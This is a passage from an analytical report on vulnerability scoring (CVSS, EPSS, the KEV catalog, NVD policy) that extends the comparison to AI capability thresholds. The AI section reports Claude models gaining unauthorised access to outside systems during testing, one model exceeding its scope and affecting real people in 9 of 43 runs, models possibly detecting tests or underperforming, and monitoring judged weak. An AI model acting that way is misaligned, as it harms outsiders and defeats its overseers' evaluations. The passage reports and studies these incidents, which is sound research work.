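*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* is much less favourable to EPSS. Koscinski and colleagues applied four systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024: CVSS, EPSS, the SSVC decision tree and the Exploitability Index, a model that scores a flaw from its description and from how often attackers have exploited the same product. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. No two systems scored above 0.03, and only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four.

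The three systems have different purposes, so such low agreement does not show which one is wrong. CVSS rates severity, EPSS estimates the chance of an attack, and SSVC recommends an action. A flaw can be devastating but of no interest to attackers. Because agreement is low, an organisation that switches systems cannot expect to repair roughly the same flaws.

EPSS looks worse when compared with actual attacks. Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in the KEV catalog. CVSS gave 12 of them a score of 7 or more, while EPSS gave nine a probability below 0.1 and had no score for another three. However, CVSS gave more than half of all 600 flaws a score of 7 or more, so catching 12 of 13 is less than twice the number expected by chance.

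Koscinski and colleagues then checked all 1,226 flaws in the catalog at the time, using each flaw's EPSS score at the start of every month until CISA listed it. Before listing, only 19.9% of the flaws had reached a probability of 0.5, and 22.4% had no EPSS score. The researchers concluded that EPSS rarely predicts exploitation.

A supporter of EPSS could reply that 50% is the wrong test. A forecast is calibrated if events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, so a calibrated forecast of a rare event will usually be low. Suppose 10,000 flaws each have a 5% chance of being exploited in the next month and another 90,000 each have a 0.1% chance. Attackers would exploit about 500 flaws in the smaller group and 90 in the larger one. A team that repaired only the smaller group would fix about 85% of the exploited flaws with a tenth of the work, even though no forecast exceeded 5%.

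The time window matters too. A flaw with a steady 3% chance of attack each month has a 31% chance of being attacked at least once in a year (1 − 0.97^12).

The evidence gives this reply some support. EPSS version 3 covered 82% of exploited flaws at a cutoff of 0.088, and the cutoff that best balanced coverage and efficiency was 0.36, also well below one half. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, CVE-2025-68613 had a probability of just 0.035 a week after publication but ranked in the top 5%, and it later joined the KEV catalog. A flaw can therefore look safe by Koscinski and colleagues' standard and still rank near the top.

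The reply depends on the probabilities being accurate. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, version 3's forecasts closely matched how often the sensors recorded attacks in December 2022, and its Brier score was 0.0162. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so 0 is perfect. Because attacks are rare, even giving every flaw the same 4% chance would have produced a low score of about 0.04. Version 3 did much better, but the result covers only attacks of the kind that its developers' sensors detect.

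The reply also does not answer every criticism of EPSS. Users cannot rank a flaw that has no score. Martinuz and Ceravolo tested EPSS as a ranking, and it still missed 24 of 40 later listings in 2025 and 8 of 11 in early 2026. Koscinski and colleagues were too harsh in treating 50% as the mark of a successful forecast, but they were right that a low EPSS score is weak evidence that a flaw is safe to ignore.

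### What the attack records miss

These results depend on which flaws count as exploited, and the sources differ widely. In December 2022, the sensors behind EPSS recorded attacks on almost 8,000 flaws, and the KEV catalog contained only 5.9% of them. By 2025, according to Jacobs, the sensors were recording attacks on around 12,000 flaws a month, while the whole catalog held 1,812 entries at a recent count. Many of the selections that Martinuz and Ceravolo had to count as misses may therefore have been flaws that attackers used. Exploited flaws missing from the catalog would lower the measured efficiency of both systems, and could favour either one if CISA tends to list a particular kind of flaw.

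The sensors have the opposite weakness of counting too much as exploitation. They record any attempt to use a flaw, even if it fails or targets a machine without the flaw, and cannot distinguish criminals from researchers running scans. According to Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all known exploited CVEs never appear in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reach more than one organisation in ten. Most flaws recorded as exploited therefore pose no practical threat to most organisations.

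The sensors miss some serious attacks. They mostly detect known attack patterns on internet-facing networks, so they can miss a new technique, or an attack on medical or industrial equipment. Symantec's records had a similar gap, because a general antivirus product is less likely to cover an attack aimed at one company.

Another problem is that the KEV catalog records when CISA listed a flaw, not when it was first attacked. If attackers used a flaw in its first week but CISA listed it in its seventh, Martinuz and Ceravolo's test treats the exploitation as a future event. The flaw's EPSS score may already reflect those attacks by day 30, in which case the test counts detection of ongoing attacks as prediction.

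The 30-day wait also excludes the most urgent cases. By day 30, CISA had listed 92 flaws from the 2025 group, more than twice the 40 it added over the next 180 days. For the early 2026 group, it had listed 33 by day 30 and added 11 later. Martinuz and Ceravolo repeated the test at seven days, when CISA had listed 70 of the 2025 flaws. EPSS then caught 23 of the next 60, and CVSS caught 14. A ranking can help with flaws that attackers are slow to exploit, but for many of the worst ones a team has about a week to respond, and sometimes less.

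None of these tests weights exploited flaws by the damage they cause, so they are an unfair test of CVSS, which is meant to measure how bad an attack would be. A rule that catches five ruinous flaws may prevent more harm than one that catches 16 minor ones. In Symantec's records, attackers preferred high-impact flaws, which gives some reason to think that severity matters. Testing this properly would require records of losses for each flaw, which Koscinski and colleagues say the field still lacks.

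Scores may also change the outcomes that researchers use to judge them. If organisations patch Critical flaws quickly, attackers have fewer targets and may ignore those flaws. Suppose that attackers would exploit 10% of Critical flaws and 2% of Medium ones if everyone patched at the same speed. If fast patching halves the rate for Critical flaws, attackers will exploit them only 2.5 times as often as Medium ones instead of five times, and the score will look less accurate as a result.

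This effect is probably real but limited. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* cites research on hundreds of companies in which the typical company repaired only 15.5% of its open flaws in a month, so attackers usually still had plenty of targets. The sensors also count attempts against systems that have already been patched. None of the studies measured the effect directly. A researcher could test for it by comparing flaws just above and just below the threshold for a repair deadline, which should be about equally attractive to attackers apart from how quickly they are repaired.

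EPSS will face the same difficulty as more organisations rely on it. Its developers said attackers might turn to low-scoring flaws once defenders neglect them, though in 2023 they knew of no evidence that this had happened.

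## How scores change after a vulnerability is disclosed

A repair deadline depends on a flaw's score on the day someone looks it up, and the score may be different a month later. The first score may arrive late, or a second organisation may score the flaw differently. New facts may show that the first score was wrong. FIRST may replace CVSS with a new version. Attackers may also start using the flaw, which makes it more dangerous but, by design, does not change its CVSS base score.

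One flaw was published in December 2025, and within three months a second organisation had scored it differently and attackers had begun to use it.

### CVE-2025-68613 from December to March

Companies use n8n to automate tasks across their other software. On 19 December 2025, the code-hosting company GitHub submitted a record of a flaw in n8n, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68613*. Under certain conditions, the flaw let anyone with an account and permission to edit workflows run any code on the n8n server. The developers had already fixed it in newer versions.

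Martinuz and Ceravolo reconstructed what a security team would have seen afterwards. On day 7, 26 December, the flaw had a CVSS score of 9.9 from a provider other than the NVD, and EPSS gave it a 3.5% chance of exploitation within 30 days. By day 30, 18 January, the NVD's analysts had added a score of 8.8, and the EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 11 March, day 82, and gave federal agencies until 25 March to deal with it.

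Inventive HQ's *CVE-2025-68613* and Intruder's *CVE-2025-68613* list CVSS vectors that differ only in Scope. If Scope is Changed, Exploitability is 3.11 and Impact is 6.05, and the formula multiplies their sum by 1.08 and rounds up to 9.9. If Scope is Unchanged, Exploitability is 2.84 and Impact is 5.87, and their sum rounds up to 8.8.

Both answers are defensible. The n8n server is supposed to isolate users' expressions from the system that runs them, so an attacker who breaks out has arguably crossed a security boundary. But the attacker's code runs with n8n's own privileges, so the damage arguably stays within n8n. Nothing in the vectors suggests that anyone learned a new fact about the flaw between the two scores.

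The table applies several rules from earlier sections to the flaw on both days.

| Rule | Day 7 (26 December) | Day 30 (18 January) |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's 2019 directive: 15 days to repair a Critical flaw, 30 for a High one | 15 days, if the scanning tool used the 9.9 | 30 days |
| Payment-card rule: fail at 4.0 or more | Fail | Fail |
| Examine the top 5% of new flaws by CVSS | Selected | Not selected |
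| Repair if EPSS is 0.088 or more | No | Yes |
| Examine the top 5% of new flaws by EPSS | Selected | Selected |
| Repair if the flaw is in the KEV catalog | No | No |

As attacks became more likely, the CVSS rules became more relaxed or stayed the same. The EPSS threshold correctly became stricter, but only after the first week.

The KEV rule was the slowest. Under the 2019 directive, an agency would have had until 10 January to repair the flaw if CISA's scanner had first found it on the agency's server on day 7, or until 17 February if the scanner had first found it on day 30. Both dates fall well before the KEV listing. The NVD entry links to a February post by the internet company Akamai about malware that targeted n8n, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-68613* includes a CISA assessment, dated 3 March, that attackers were actively exploiting the flaw. So the severity rule would have done better here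 than waiting for proof of attacks, although it does so by requiring agencies to repair a great many flaws that nobody attacks.

The 8.8 also did not replace the 9.9 everywhere. Inventive HQ still showed 9.9 after the March deadline, while Intruder shows 8.8. Two teams could look up the flaw on the same day and put it in different severity bands. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (2026) describes this as a general problem that arises because databases update their records independently and new findings do not reach all of them at once.

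### How much a priority list changes in three weeks

Martinuz and Ceravolo also measured how much each system's top 5% changed between day 7 and day 30. Among flaws published in 2025, 24.6% of the entries on the CVSS list were new by day 30, compared with 13.5% on the EPSS list. For early 2026, the figures were 20.1% and 15.4%.

The score designed to stay constant produced the less stable list, partly because many flaws had no score at first. Of the 2025 flaws, 20.1% had no usable version 3 score on day 7, and 17.6% had none on day 30. Thousands of flaws were also tied at 9.8, and ties were broken in favor of the earliest publication date. An older flaw that received its 9.8 late could therefore push a newer one off the list, even if the newer flaw's score had not changed.

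Further down the ranking, flaws moved more under EPSS than under CVSS. In 2025, the 10% of flaws that moved most shifted by at least 7.6% of the ranking's length (about 2,900 places) under EPSS and at least 3.6% (about 1,400 places) under CVSS. A team that works only from the top of the list would see little of this movement, but teams would need to recheck any low-ranked flaws they had already decided to ignore.

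### Scores that arrive late

For *Half-Day Vulnerabilities*, Khanmohammadi and Khoury (2023) downloaded the NVD's data every midnight from June to August 2021. Of the 14,896 flaws they recorded, 35% first appeared without a version 3 score. About 69% of those received one before the study ended, after an average of 11.6 days. The true average delay was longer, because that figure leaves out flaws that still had no score when the downloads stopped.

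A rule that acts on scores of 9.0 or more will treat a missing score as safe unless it specifies a default. That would be a poor assumption, because 57% of the late scores in Khanmohammadi and Khoury's breakdown were High or Critical, close to the 66% for flaws that had a score from the start. CISA's 2019 directive used the scanning tool's own rating when a score was missing, so agencies had a deadline while they waited.

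Scoring delays were getting shorter until the NVD's backlog reversed the trend. *A Look at the Time Delays in CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2018) analysed more than 80,000 flaws and found that waiting times fell from year to year and that a flaw's severity made no clear difference to how long it waited. According to Expert Insights' *Research Reveals Major Flaws In CVE Program*, the software company Sonatype put the average wait for an NVD score in 2025 at six weeks, with some flaws waiting more than 50 weeks. Sonatype sells security tools, so it has an interest in making the public database look slow.

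Measuring these delays also requires reliable publication dates. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports that MITRE blames the errors on an old system that it plans to retire in 2027. Small date errors may not matter much when the delay is a few weeks, but they may invalidate a claim about the first hours after publication.

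### From bug report to public database

Software developers often have to act long before a flaw has a CVSS score. In *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources*, Croft, Babar and Li (2021) followed 2,455 reports of security bugs in the Firefox browser through three stages. The person who finds a bug usually rates it in Bugzilla, Firefox's bug tracker. The security team at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rates it again for a public advisory a median of 65 days later. The bug reaches the NVD a median of 13 days after that.

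The first rating, in Bugzilla, was usually the lowest. It was below the advisory's for 74% of the reports and below the NVD's for 48%. The two groups of security experts also differed. Mozilla's team rated 44% of the bugs higher than the NVD did. The rank correlation was 0.35 between Bugzilla and the advisory, 0.26 between Bugzilla and the NVD, and 0.62 between the advisory and the NVD. Of ten flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 77, only two had the same rank in all three places.

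Each stage had different raters and a different scale, so these figures do not show one score changing over time. Bugzilla's scale also covers ordinary bugs and measures how badly they disrupt users, so a flaw that lets an attacker in without any visible effect could reasonably rate low. Croft and colleagues also had to convert the three scales to a common one, and they used CVSS version 2 with a Critical band they added.

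The first rating still had consequences because developers gave 94% of the bugs a repair priority before Mozilla's security team had assessed them. Bugs that the reporter and the security team rated differently tended to get a lower priority. A bug had often had the wrong priority for two months by the time the security team gave its better-informed rating.

More experienced reporters were more likely to give a rating that the security team later contradicted. Croft and colleagues suggest that these reporters may be busier or less cautious, or may know the software well without knowing much about security. Bugs that involved crashes were also more likely to get a misleading first rating, perhaps because crashes are so common that reporters stop seeing them as a security problem. A company could use findings like these to choose which early ratings to check.

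### Corrections and new versions

Some revisions are predictable because NIST's staff assume the worst about any detail that a vendor leaves out. When the detail emerges, it can confirm or lower the score but should rarely raise it. Plugin Vulnerabilities (2022), a service that tracks flaws in add-ons for WordPress websites, describes the NVD apparently lowering an assessment after the company contacted it. A score based on sparse information is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate, but users can't tell from the number alone which of the two they have.

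Better descriptions slightly reduce the need for such guesses. In Zhang and colleagues' regression on about 44,000 flaws, each extra word in a description lowered the odds of disagreement between the NVD and the CNA by 0.2%. At that rate, 50 more words would lower them by about 10%.

No large study seems to have measured how many NVD scores later change, by how much, in which direction and how soon. The data exist, since NVD's *CVE FAQs* explains that the NVD publishes a changelog for every CVE. RogoLabs' *CVE Update Analysis Report* found that 95% of 318,228 CVE records had changed at least once, but only 16% within 30 days. Those counts include any edit, such as a new link, so they reveal little about score changes. The changelogs also have gaps. Martinuz and Ceravolo found six flaws whose current vectors differed from the ones they had reconstructed from the log, with no entry showing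 when the change had happened. An auditor might be unable to find out which deadline applied to one of those flaws on a given day.

A new version of CVSS can change a flaw's score even if no one has learned anything new about the flaw. *Streamlining Security Vulnerability Triage with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's memory, was Medium under version 2 and is High under version 3. The paper argues that it should be Critical under modern standards. Answering the version 3.1 questions correctly can't produce that rating, because a flaw that only reveals data scores at most 7.5 if Scope is Unchanged and 8.6 if it is Changed. Heartbleed could be rated Critical only if the formula changed.

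Other flaws' scores fell. Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, gives the example of a flaw exploited through a malicious file that the victim opens in a separate program, such as a PDF in Adobe Reader. Such a flaw scored 9.3 under version 2 and scores 7.8 under version 3. With the move to version 4.0, scores between 4.0 and 9.0 tend to rise slightly, while those of Critical flaws often stay the same or fall, according to Kaspersky's *All about CVSS*.

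The NVD does not rescore old flaws when a new version of the scoring system appears. This keeps old scores stable, but a company with a long backlog may be comparing numbers from different scales. A rule that covers everything rated High would miss a flaw like Heartbleed if it had only a version 2 score, but would cover an identical flaw found a few years later.

### NIST's April 2026 policy

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped routinely adding its own score where a CNA had already supplied one. It also stopped re-analysing every enriched record that was later modified. Its staff now re-analyse a record only if they know of a modification that "materially impacts" the enrichment data, although users can request re-analysis by email. NIST also moved all backlogged flaws published before 1 March 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category. None of these were in the KEV catalog, because NIST had always prioritised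 flaws listed there.

The security company VulnCheck estimated at the time that about 10,000 flaws with 2025 identifiers had no CVSS score, and that NIST had enriched about 14,000, or 32% of that year's flaws (The Hacker News, 2026). VulnCheck's count excludes flaws with older identifiers that NIST also worked on in 2025. According to a dashboard by the writer Dror Poleg, the NVD's own severity ratings covered more than 90% of new CVEs in early 2024 and about an eighth by mid-2026.

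Security professionals disagreed about whether this mattered. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck credited NIST with setting clear expectations but warned that many flaws now had "no clear path to enrichment" for organisations that rely on NIST alone. David Lindner of Contrast Security thought the change would push the industry to prioritise actual exposure over theoretical severity.

The policy should make scores more stable. If it had applied in December 2025, NIST's staff would probably not have added the 8.8 to the n8n flaw, and its score would have stayed at 9.9. Attackers later used the flaw, so the higher score would have served defenders better. With another flaw, the policy could easily have preserved the lower score instead. Baines's *Who to Trust?* discusses a 2023 Microsoft flaw that Microsoft scored at 7.5 and NIST at 9.1.

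This kind of stability does not make a score more accurate. Before the change, the NVD and the CNAs disagreed on most of the flaws that both had scored. Users who saw both scores could at least tell when the severity was in doubt, which they can't do from the CNA's score alone.

The second score also seems to have been a real check. Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of a disagreement were about eight times higher when the CNA had scored first than when the NVD had. If the NVD's analysts had simply copied the CNAs' scores, disagreement would probably have been less likely when the CNA scored first. The effect was weaker for CNAs that are vendors, for which the regression's coefficients imply odds about 2.7 times higher. The comparison isn't an experiment, though, and the flaws that CNAs scored first may have been harder to agree on. One CNA told Zhang and colleagues that its peers'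 scores may be more reliable than the NVD's, because the NVD handles too many flaws to test each one in depth. A CNA has an obvious interest in that view, but it may be right.

The loss is also smaller than it looks, because with the backlog, most of the flaws for which a second opinion might have mattered already weren't getting one in time. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data for 2025, only 15% of the flaws that later joined the KEV catalog (6 of 40) had a score from the NVD's own analysts on day 30, compared with 19.6% of other flaws.

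The new limit on re-analysis could do more harm, because an edited record may contain new facts, while a second opinion on the same facts often adds only another opinion. NIST's exception for material changes is sensible, but its staff have to learn of a change before they can judge whether it is material. Requests by email will help most where someone has a reason to complain, such as a vendor whose product has an embarrassing 9.8. A customer relying on a mistaken 5.0 probably doesn't know there is anything to ask about. If so, NIST's corrections will tend to lower scores, even if some scores are too high and others too low.

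NIST could restore part of the check with little extra work by rescoring a random sample. Rescoring 1,000 flaws, about 2% of what its staff enriched in 2025, would show how often NIST and the CNAs disagree, to within about three percentage points. This would not correct the other scores, but users would know how far to trust them. NIST is still deciding what the database should become, and in August it asked for public comments on modernising it for AI-assisted research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

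### What to do with a deadline that is already running

Changing scores cause problems for a gate whose rules cover only the score on a single day. Suppose an agency follows CISA's 2019 deadlines, and a scan first finds a flaw with a score of 8.8 on 1 March. The deadline is 31 March. On 20 March, the score rises to 9.8, which allows only 15 days.

If the 15 days still count from detection, the deadline was 16 March and the agency is already late through no fault of its own. If they count from the new score, the deadline moves from 31 March to 4 April, so the agency gets four more days because the flaw turned out to be worse. The simplest solution is to use the old deadline or 15 days from the change, whichever comes first, which would keep the deadline at 31 March in this case.

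Score reductions also need a rule. If any lower score immediately extends a deadline, an agency can choose the provider with the lowest score. The n8n flaw had two published scores, and an agency that used the 8.8 would have had twice as much time. A stricter rule would name one source in advance and accept a reduction only when someone can identify the metric that changed and the fact that justified the change. The switch from Changed to Unchanged Scope would probably not qualify, but proof that an attack needs an unusual configuration would.

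How quickly the gate responds should also depend on the reason for the change. Evidence of attacks should shorten a deadline immediately, even though the base score stays the same. A new version of CVSS should not alter deadlines that are already running, but the rule's owner should check how many flaws would cross the rule's thresholds under the new version before adopting it.

A score can also change after people have made decisions based on it. If it falls after a company has installed a patch, the company has lost some staff time and can leave the patch in place. If the company switched off a service instead, it needs to know who may switch it back on and on what evidence. A rise is harder to handle when the first score led someone to do nothing, because the flaw may no longer be on anyone's list. Someone has to keep a record of flaws that scored below the threshold and check them again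 when their scores change. An AI developer would need the same kind of record in case a released model turns out to be more capable than it was in testing, though the developer can act on the new result only if it still controls the model.

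## Whether AI capability thresholds pass the same three tests

Researchers have checked CVSS against tens of thousands of flaws. AI developers have made far fewer capability determinations, usually about their own models. In several cases an outside assessor examined the same model, so there is some evidence about how reliable these determinations are.

### Whether two assessors agree

The clearest disagreement concerns the models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 and assessed in a report that August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A gate depends on whether a model has crossed the threshold, so this disagreement matters even though both organisations considered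 the risk low.

Missing information explains little of the difference between the two expert teams. Unlike CVSS raters who work from short descriptions, METR had a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

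Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions keep readers from finding the exact judgement they dispute, which a CVSS vector would let them do.

METR's October review covers another part of the same report, on the risk that a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) causes a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the quality of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently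 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The doubt about detection is the most serious of these criticisms. Suppose Anthropic's methods would produce a finding of "low" risk 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially put the chance of high risk at 10% should lower it only to 8.6% after reading that finding, so the finding is very weak evidence even if it is correct.

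Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on Anthropic's previous report, which rated the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development as "very low". METR (2026) agreed with that rating, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It relied on later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Part of Anthropic's case was a small internal survey about how staff used the model, in which Anthropic counted one missing answer as a negative. That assumption favored Anthropic's case, whereas NIST's staff assume the worst when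 details of a software flaw are missing.

In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk. This is weak evidence of reliability because the ratings were all "low" or "very low". If assessors rate nearly every model that way, they will agree almost every time, even if none of them can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Agreement will be stronger evidence once some models deserve a different rating.

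The assessors were not fully independent either. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, with ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. Assessors who rely on the same source tend to agree, as two CVSS raters would if both relied on the vendor's account of a flaw.

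### How far the measurements can move

Some disagreements arise because the measurements are imprecise. METR often summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had guessed how long people would need for many of them. If a developer had set a threshold at 24 hours, this model could have been on either side of it.

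A single evaluator can also get different results from the same test runs. METR's original method treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in these averages as large as the usual difference between people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, turning 12 hours into about 5 or about 28. Accounting for failed human attempts, which the original method ignores, raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

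Tests can also become too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded from the general trend and some information from Anthropic that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR added that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

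A developer might have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same tests if it assumed a threshold had been crossed unless it could rule that out, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. Anthropic now acts as though its models can significantly help people create, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, according to a news report on Webull. It also raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

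Whether a developer declares a threshold crossed therefore depends on the burden of proof as well as on the model. Weak testing makes that declaration more likely if the developer must show that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, and less likely if the developer must show that it has. Readers need to know which rule the developer used to interpret the result.

The wording of thresholds also leaves room for disagreement, especially about who the user is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the main developers' cyber thresholds. Microsoft's High level refers to help for a "low- to medium-skilled actor". Amazon's threshold refers to a moderately skilled actor, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. Magic, a smaller developer, is more specific. One of its tests is whether a talented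 computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

Suppose one team tests a model with security students, whose success rate at breaking into a practice network rises from 10% to 40%. Another team tests it with office workers, whose rate rises from 0% to 1%. Both groups could count as "low- to medium-skilled", but the first team would probably report that the model had crossed the threshold and the second that it had not.

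Terms for the amount of harm are just as vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition.

Models may also detect that they are being tested, or perform below their real ability, so a low result can be wrong even when every assessor agrees on it.

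Nobody seems to have repeated Wunder and colleagues' experiment with AI thresholds. A researcher could give 20 qualified assessors the same file on one model and ask each separately whether the model had crossed a given threshold. This would cost much less than running the evaluations, and it would show how much of the disagreement comes from the assessors rather than from the evidence.

### Whether crossing a threshold predicts harm

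Researchers could test CVSS and EPSS because each flaw has an identifier and somebody records whether attackers have used it. No equivalent of the KEV catalog links crossed AI capability thresholds to later harm. Such a list would have to record which model was behind each incident, what its developer had determined at the time about whether it crossed a threshold, whether safeguards were on, and how much of the harm would have happened anyway. The last item is the hardest because, while attackers cannot exploit a flaw that does not exist, a criminal who used a chatbot might have done the same harm using a search engine.

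Developers' claims are also hard to check against events. Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly verify or falsify. A "low" risk rating has no agreed probability, so neither a single disaster nor several years without one would prove whether the rating was right.

Records of individual incidents exist. Jackson and colleagues describe two misuse cases from 2025 that Anthropic investigated. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, with ransom demands of up to $500,000. In the second, reported that November, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical operations in a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group.

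These cases show that AI can do much of the work of a real attack, including for someone with little skill. But they do not test a cyber threshold, because Anthropic's policy that year listed cyberattacks as a danger without setting a threshold for them. The cases also lack a comparison group, such as similar criminals without AI.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during safety testing. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts from runs with internet access that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million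 transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 35%.

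Unlike the figures in most incident reports, this one has a denominator. However, it describes one test with the usual cyber safeguards off, so it does not give the rate of harm for a released model. The incidents also depended on what the models did with their abilities, and a capability threshold covers only the abilities.

Anthropic's searches also show that a public list would be hard to build. CISA can learn of an exploited flaw from any victim or security company, but the main evidence for many AI incidents is in transcripts that only the developer or tester holds. Even Anthropic overlooked one of four cases at first.

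A full list would still not settle whether thresholds predict harm, because developers add safeguards to the models that cross them. These safeguards probably distort the record more than patching does for CVSS, because a company that protects a model usually protects every copy that outsiders can use. If models above a threshold were ten times as dangerous as those below it, but their safeguards stopped 95% of the harm, they would cause half as much harm as the others, and the threshold would seem to predict safety. Models with downloadable weights are the closest thing to an unprotected comparison group, since users can remove many of the safeguards.

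Overall crime figures are too coarse to help much. Epoch AI, a research group, published data on whether stronger cyber abilities are affecting people's lives, and found that incidents have been flat since the release of Claude Fable 5 (listed in Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This counts against a sudden wave of AI-driven attacks. But a flat total could also mean that the safeguards work, that attackers have been slow to adopt the new models, or that the extra attacks are too few to notice. If incidents normally vary by 5% around 10,000 a year, 200 extra attacks would not stand out.

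### What uplift studies can add

Researchers can run an uplift study without waiting for harm to occur. They give some participants access to a model and others only ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a step towards a dangerous goal. Because they assign access at random, the difference between the groups estimates what the model adds.

Such studies need many participants when success is rare. If 5% of novices succeed without the model and 10% with it, researchers need about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A smaller trial could easily miss a doubling of the success rate.

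Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for the company's strong biological safeguards, in a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He also wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. He did not give the trials' design or numbers there, so readers cannot judge from his reply how strong the evidence was.

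For thresholds on automated AI research, evaluators can look for uplift in ordinary work. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR sees reasons to doubt the size of the effect, and it criticised Anthropic's staff survey partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

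METR's November assessment of Anthropic used a wider range of evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. This estimate is much closer than a benchmark score to the outcome that a research threshold is supposed to warn about, but it has no control group, so other factors, such as more staff or more computing power, may have contributed to the acceleration.

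Benchmark scores can also overstate what a model does at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected because real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks. Naam's estimates also convert one benchmark measure into another, which adds error.

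METR's and Naam's findings can both be true. Models may speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks, even if they cannot manage long ones alone. A threshold based on the length of task a model can complete would then trigger too late.

### How quickly a determination goes out of date

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

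Costs are changing at a similar pace. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The table shows what the two estimates imply for an aging determination if the trends continue.

| Time since the determination | Longest time horizon available | Cost of the same performance |
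|---|---|---|
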